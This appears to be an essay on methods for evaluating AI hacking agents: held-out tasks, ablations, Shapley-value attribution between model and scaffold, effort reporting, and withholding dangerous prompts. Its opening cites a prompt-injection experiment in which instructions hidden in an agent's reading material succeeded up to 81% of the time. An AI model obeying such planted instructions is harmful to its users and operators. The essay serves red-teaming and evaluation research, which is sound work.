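Held-out tasks show whether an improvement is general. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* describes a 2025 experiment at NIST on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read. The researchers developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on held-out ones. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The gain carried over to new tasks, so fitting to individual tasks can't be the main explanation. But the gain came from attacks the researchers had developed,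 so a good held-out score is no evidence that the skill is the model's.

The choice of held-out tasks also matters, because the purpose-built tool in the encrypted-note example would still work on new notes whose keys came from a clock. Evaluators should say how the held-out tasks differ from the development tasks, and preferably have someone else choose them.

Removing a component shows whether the agent needed it, but removing components one at a time, as Palisade did, can miss the value of those that duplicate each other. Suppose a scaffold has two tools and either can find the flaw. Removing either one alone makes it look useless, but removing both could reduce the score to zero. *SkillShapley* (2026) studied this problem in the written instructions that agents follow for particular jobs. It ranked the steps by the effect of removing each one alone, and by their average effect across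 combinations. Performance fell fastest when the steps removed were those ranked highest by the combination method.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components. The components sometimes interfered with each other, and the pattern reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one. In 183 comparisons, a component helped more when added to a larger set of components than to a smaller one. An ablation on one model is therefore a poor guide to the same component's effect on another.

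Testing every combination of components soon takes too many runs. With 40 tasks and one attempt at each, five components require 1,280 runs and ten require 40,960. It takes fewer runs to remove each component alone and then remove groups that do similar jobs, such as all the tools that search for flaws.

An ablation should also change only one thing. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) notes that extra guidance, more computing, limits on the agent's actions and chances to fix mistakes can all affect success. It asks researchers to state what support they changed, which outcome it affected and what resources it used. For example, if a checking step lets the agent try again after a failure, the agent without that step should get the same number of attempts, because otherwise the ablation measures the value of a second try.

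Even a clean ablation can't show that a component did the model's work for it. If evaluators remove the command line, the score will collapse, even though the command line is only a way to run commands and plays no part in planning the attack.

Replacing the model tests this more directly. If a much weaker model or a simple rule does just as well in the same scaffold, the original model contributed little on those tasks. Incalmo still needs this test, with a script choosing among its five attack tasks. Project Zero's buffer-overflow results with Naptime are a partial example, since the tools that greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

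A failed replacement is harder to interpret. A weak model may understand the attack but write commands in the wrong format, which METR would call a spurious failure. A simple rule avoids formatting mistakes, but it is practical only when the scaffold offers a short menu of actions, because nobody can write a short rule that chooses sensibly among all the commands an agent could type.

Evaluators can also replace the model in only part of the agent. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) introduces CapaBench, which divides an agent into four modules and tests all 16 ways of assigning each module either a default model or the model under test. In a hacking agent, this could show that planning needs the stronger model while a cheaper one can read the scan results.

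An independent rebuild tests how much a result depends on the team that built the agent. A second team would build its own agent with the same model, practice tasks, general tools and number of working hours, but without the first team's prompts or code. Both agents would run on tasks that neither team had seen. Similar scores would suggest that other competent engineers could get the same result. If the second team did much worse, it might have been less skilled, or the first team might have had an unusually good idea or seen something it shouldn't have. One rebuild couldn't distinguish these explanations, so several would be better.

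Sarafoglou et al. (2024), in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, describe similar projects in other sciences, in which independent teams analyse the same data to see whether a claim survives different reasonable methods. They warn that collecting only one number from each team doesn't show how the team's choices affected the outcome, and they developed an 18-item survey, with input from 37 experts, to collect more information. Teams that rebuild a hacking agent should likewise record what they tried. Agreement between their results still wouldn't show whether the model deserves the credit, because two good teams might write the same tool for the hardest step.

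Palisade's open competitions are probably the closest existing example, but the teams chose their own models and Palisade didn't control how long they worked.

### Dividing a 60-point rise

Evaluators who have results for two models and two set-ups may want to state how much of an improvement came from the scaffold. This is difficult, as an invented example shows.

| | Plain agent | Specialised scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
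|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Strong model | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Gain from the stronger model | 45 points | 10 points | |

The score rises by 60 points from the weak model in a plain agent to the strong model in the scaffold. The share credited to each change depends on which one the team makes first. If it adds the scaffold first, the scaffold accounts for 50 points and the stronger model for 10. If it changes the model first, the model accounts for 45 and the scaffold for 15.

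One common solution is to average over the two orders:

scaffold's credit = (50 + 15) / 2 = 32.5 points

model's credit = (45 + 10) / 2 = 27.5 points

This average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses it to divide a lender's forecasting error among three parts of its forecast. The Shapley value is appealing because the credits always add up to the whole and nobody has to choose which change came first.

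But the average is a convention, as a concrete version of the example shows. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and the strong model in the scaffold solves a task exactly when the scaffold alone or the stronger model alone would have been enough. Of the 60 extra tasks, 15 then need the scaffold, 10 need the stronger model, and the other 35 can be solved with either one alone. The Shapley value credits each change with half of those 35, but nothing about the tasks makes half the right share, since either change would have solved all 35 without the other.

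*CO-GRAFT* (2026) makes the same point about search agents. It divides the gain from extra training among four roles that the model plays, and measures all 15 contributions from single roles and from roles acting together. The Shapley value splits each joint contribution equally among the roles involved, so it doesn't show which roles depend on each other. This hardly mattered for one small model, where the reasoning role added 18.8 points alone and had a Shapley value of 20.6. In another case, reasoning earned credit only when the newly trained model also made the decisions, so a separate figure for reasoning was misleading.

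In the invented example, the joint contribution is 60 − 50 − 45, or −35 points, which is larger in magnitude than either party's credit. The split also depends on how finely the evaluators divide the scaffold. Suppose it consists of a prompt and a set of tools, and neither helps either model without the other. If the evaluators count them as separate contributors, the Shapley value gives 13.3 points to each and 33.3 to the model. The model's credit rises by almost six points, though no score has changed.

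Other standard methods give different answers. *MedicalHarness* calculates a "harness share", the part of the variation in scores that comes from the scaffold or from its fit with particular models. For the four scores above, ignoring variation between runs, that share is 64%, or 50% if the fit is left out. The Shapley value attributes 54% of the rise to the scaffold.

With only 40 tasks, the test also can't show whether the scaffold or the model contributed more. The scaffold's credit exceeds the model's by five points, which is the difference between the weak model's score with the scaffold and the strong model's score without it. If the two scores are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 11 points. It would take about 750 tasks for a five-point difference to be statistically significant.

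It is better to report all four scores, then the comparison that answers a particular question. A developer who wants to know how much the strong model would help attackers who already have the scaffold should use the 10-point difference. Someone deciding whether to publish the scaffold would look at the 50 points it adds to the weak model and the 15 it adds to the strong one. Neither of them needs the average contributions, which are 32.5 points for the scaffold and 27.5 for the model.

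Zhang and colleagues recommend a larger version of this table, which they call a factorial protocol. Researchers run several models in several scaffolds, then report how much of the variation in results comes from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. They also report how many times the models' ranking changes between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues accept a locked-harness protocol as an alternative, in which every model runs in one specified scaffold, as on Vals AI's leaderboard.

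Larger tables give conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds often matter at least as much as models on long tasks. In one of their examples, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other on a coding test in the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold shifted Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Across its benchmarks, the range between models was 5.2 times as large as the range between scaffolds.

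The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* also fits a formula with one term for the model and one for the scaffold but none for how the two interact, so a scaffold that helped half of the models and hurt the other half equally would appear to have no effect.

*ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five general-purpose scaffolds on everyday tasks. A model's score typically differed from its own average by between 1.4 and 4.7 points, depending on the scaffold, though one model dropped by 9.2 points in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra in the Pi scaffold and Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes tied for first place with 65.3%. None of these scaffolds was built for the test, so the modest differences between them don't put an upper limit on what a specialised hacking scaffold could add. A factorial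 comparison would have to include one to measure that.

### A short record of the evaluators' work

Evaluators could publish most of what readers need in a table of seven rows. The entries on the right are invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | Time spent on prompts, tools and workflow | 310 hours, 120 of them after the first full run |
| Expertise | The skills of the people who did the work | Two penetration testers, two programmers |
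| Revisions | Number of versions, and how many followed a look at failed runs | 46 versions, 31 after reading failures |
| Tasks seen | Which tasks anyone used or read during development | 60 for development, 40 unseen until the final run |
| Prompts and tools | What is public, what is new, and what the team wrote for these tasks | Public coding agent, new 900-word prompt, two new tool wrappers |
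| Budgets | Attempts, turns, tokens, time and money per task | Three attempts, 20 million tokens each, $12 on average |
| Discarded configurations | How many the team tried, with their scores | Nine, scoring 31 to 52% on the development tasks |

The second figure in the revisions row is important for judging whether a prompt is task-tuned. Software teams already keep a history of every change to their code, so counting versions takes a few minutes. Recording the reason for each change takes more discipline, but readers can later use that record to tell textbook advice from a response to a recent failure. The network also describes preregistration, in which researchers write down and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they begin work with the model. This would make it harder to relabel a development run as the final test.

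Person-hours are an imperfect measure. An expert may do in an afternoon what takes a beginner a month, which is why the template also has a row for expertise. A team that starts from somebody else's scaffold benefits from work that its own hours don't include, so it should name that scaffold and its version. Automatic searches like AgentFlow's replace human revision with computing, so evaluators who use them should report the computing used in the search as well as the hours they spent designing it.

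Lines of code are a worse measure. Some lines do much more than others, and good engineering often makes a scaffold shorter. Zhang and colleagues cite an example from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The team presumably had to work out which tools to remove, but by line count the result would look like less effort. Line counts also exclude the hours spent reading failed runs, which may lead to only one new sentence in a prompt. And since language models can now write thousands of lines in minutes, a long program is no longer good evidence of human work.

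Besides a single total, evaluators can show how the score grew as they worked. They could save the scaffold after 8, 40 and 200 hours and later run all three versions on the held-out tasks. They should wait until development is over to run these tests, because seeing the scores earlier may lead them to tune to the held-out tasks. Scores of 20%, 45% and 48% would suggest that the team had little left to gain with its methods. Scores of 20%, 45% and 70% would suggest that another month might reveal much more, and that the final score is a weak lower bound on what the model could do.

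### When publishing the prompt would be dangerous

Some prompts and tools would help criminals if evaluators published them in full. But withholding them completely makes a result hard to check, as with the first GPT-4 study, whose prompt is available only on request. ISED suggests disclosing different amounts to different audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more under suitable controls, and the model's developer may need the full details to fix the problem.

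ISED recommends explaining how the evaluators created and checked a dangerous set of test questions, with descriptive data and possibly some artificial examples. The same approach would work for a scaffold. Without printing the prompt, a team could state its length, which kinds of flaw it covers, how many of its instructions apply to almost any task, and how many the team added after seeing a particular failure. For each tool, the team could state whether it only displays information, searches for flaws or carries out an attack.

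Readers would still have to trust the team's description. An outside reviewer with access to the prompt could check that description by sorting the instructions themselves and publishing only the counts. The team could also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A regulator who later received the prompt could then confirm that it was the one used in the test. The fingerprint of a long prompt reveals nothing useful about its contents, so it can't help anyone judge whether the prompt was fair.

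*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post, proposes that a company that keeps its scaffold private also run the same model in the most powerful relevant open-source scaffold and publish both scores. Readers can then compare the two without access to the private scaffold. If the private scaffold scores 62% and the public one 58%, the hidden parts can't account for much of the result, at least on those tasks. If the public one scores only 15%, most of the result depends on something readers can't inspect, and an outside review is most valuable in that case.

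Evaluators also have a reason to withhold tasks that aren't dangerous, because later models may learn published ones in training. ISED therefore proposes withholding part of each test. It argues that this part must be large to reduce the risk substantially, because developers can generate new training material from whatever is released. An independent body could keep the private tasks and run other teams' agents on them. Those teams could then publish their scaffolds for others to check without revealing the private tasks.
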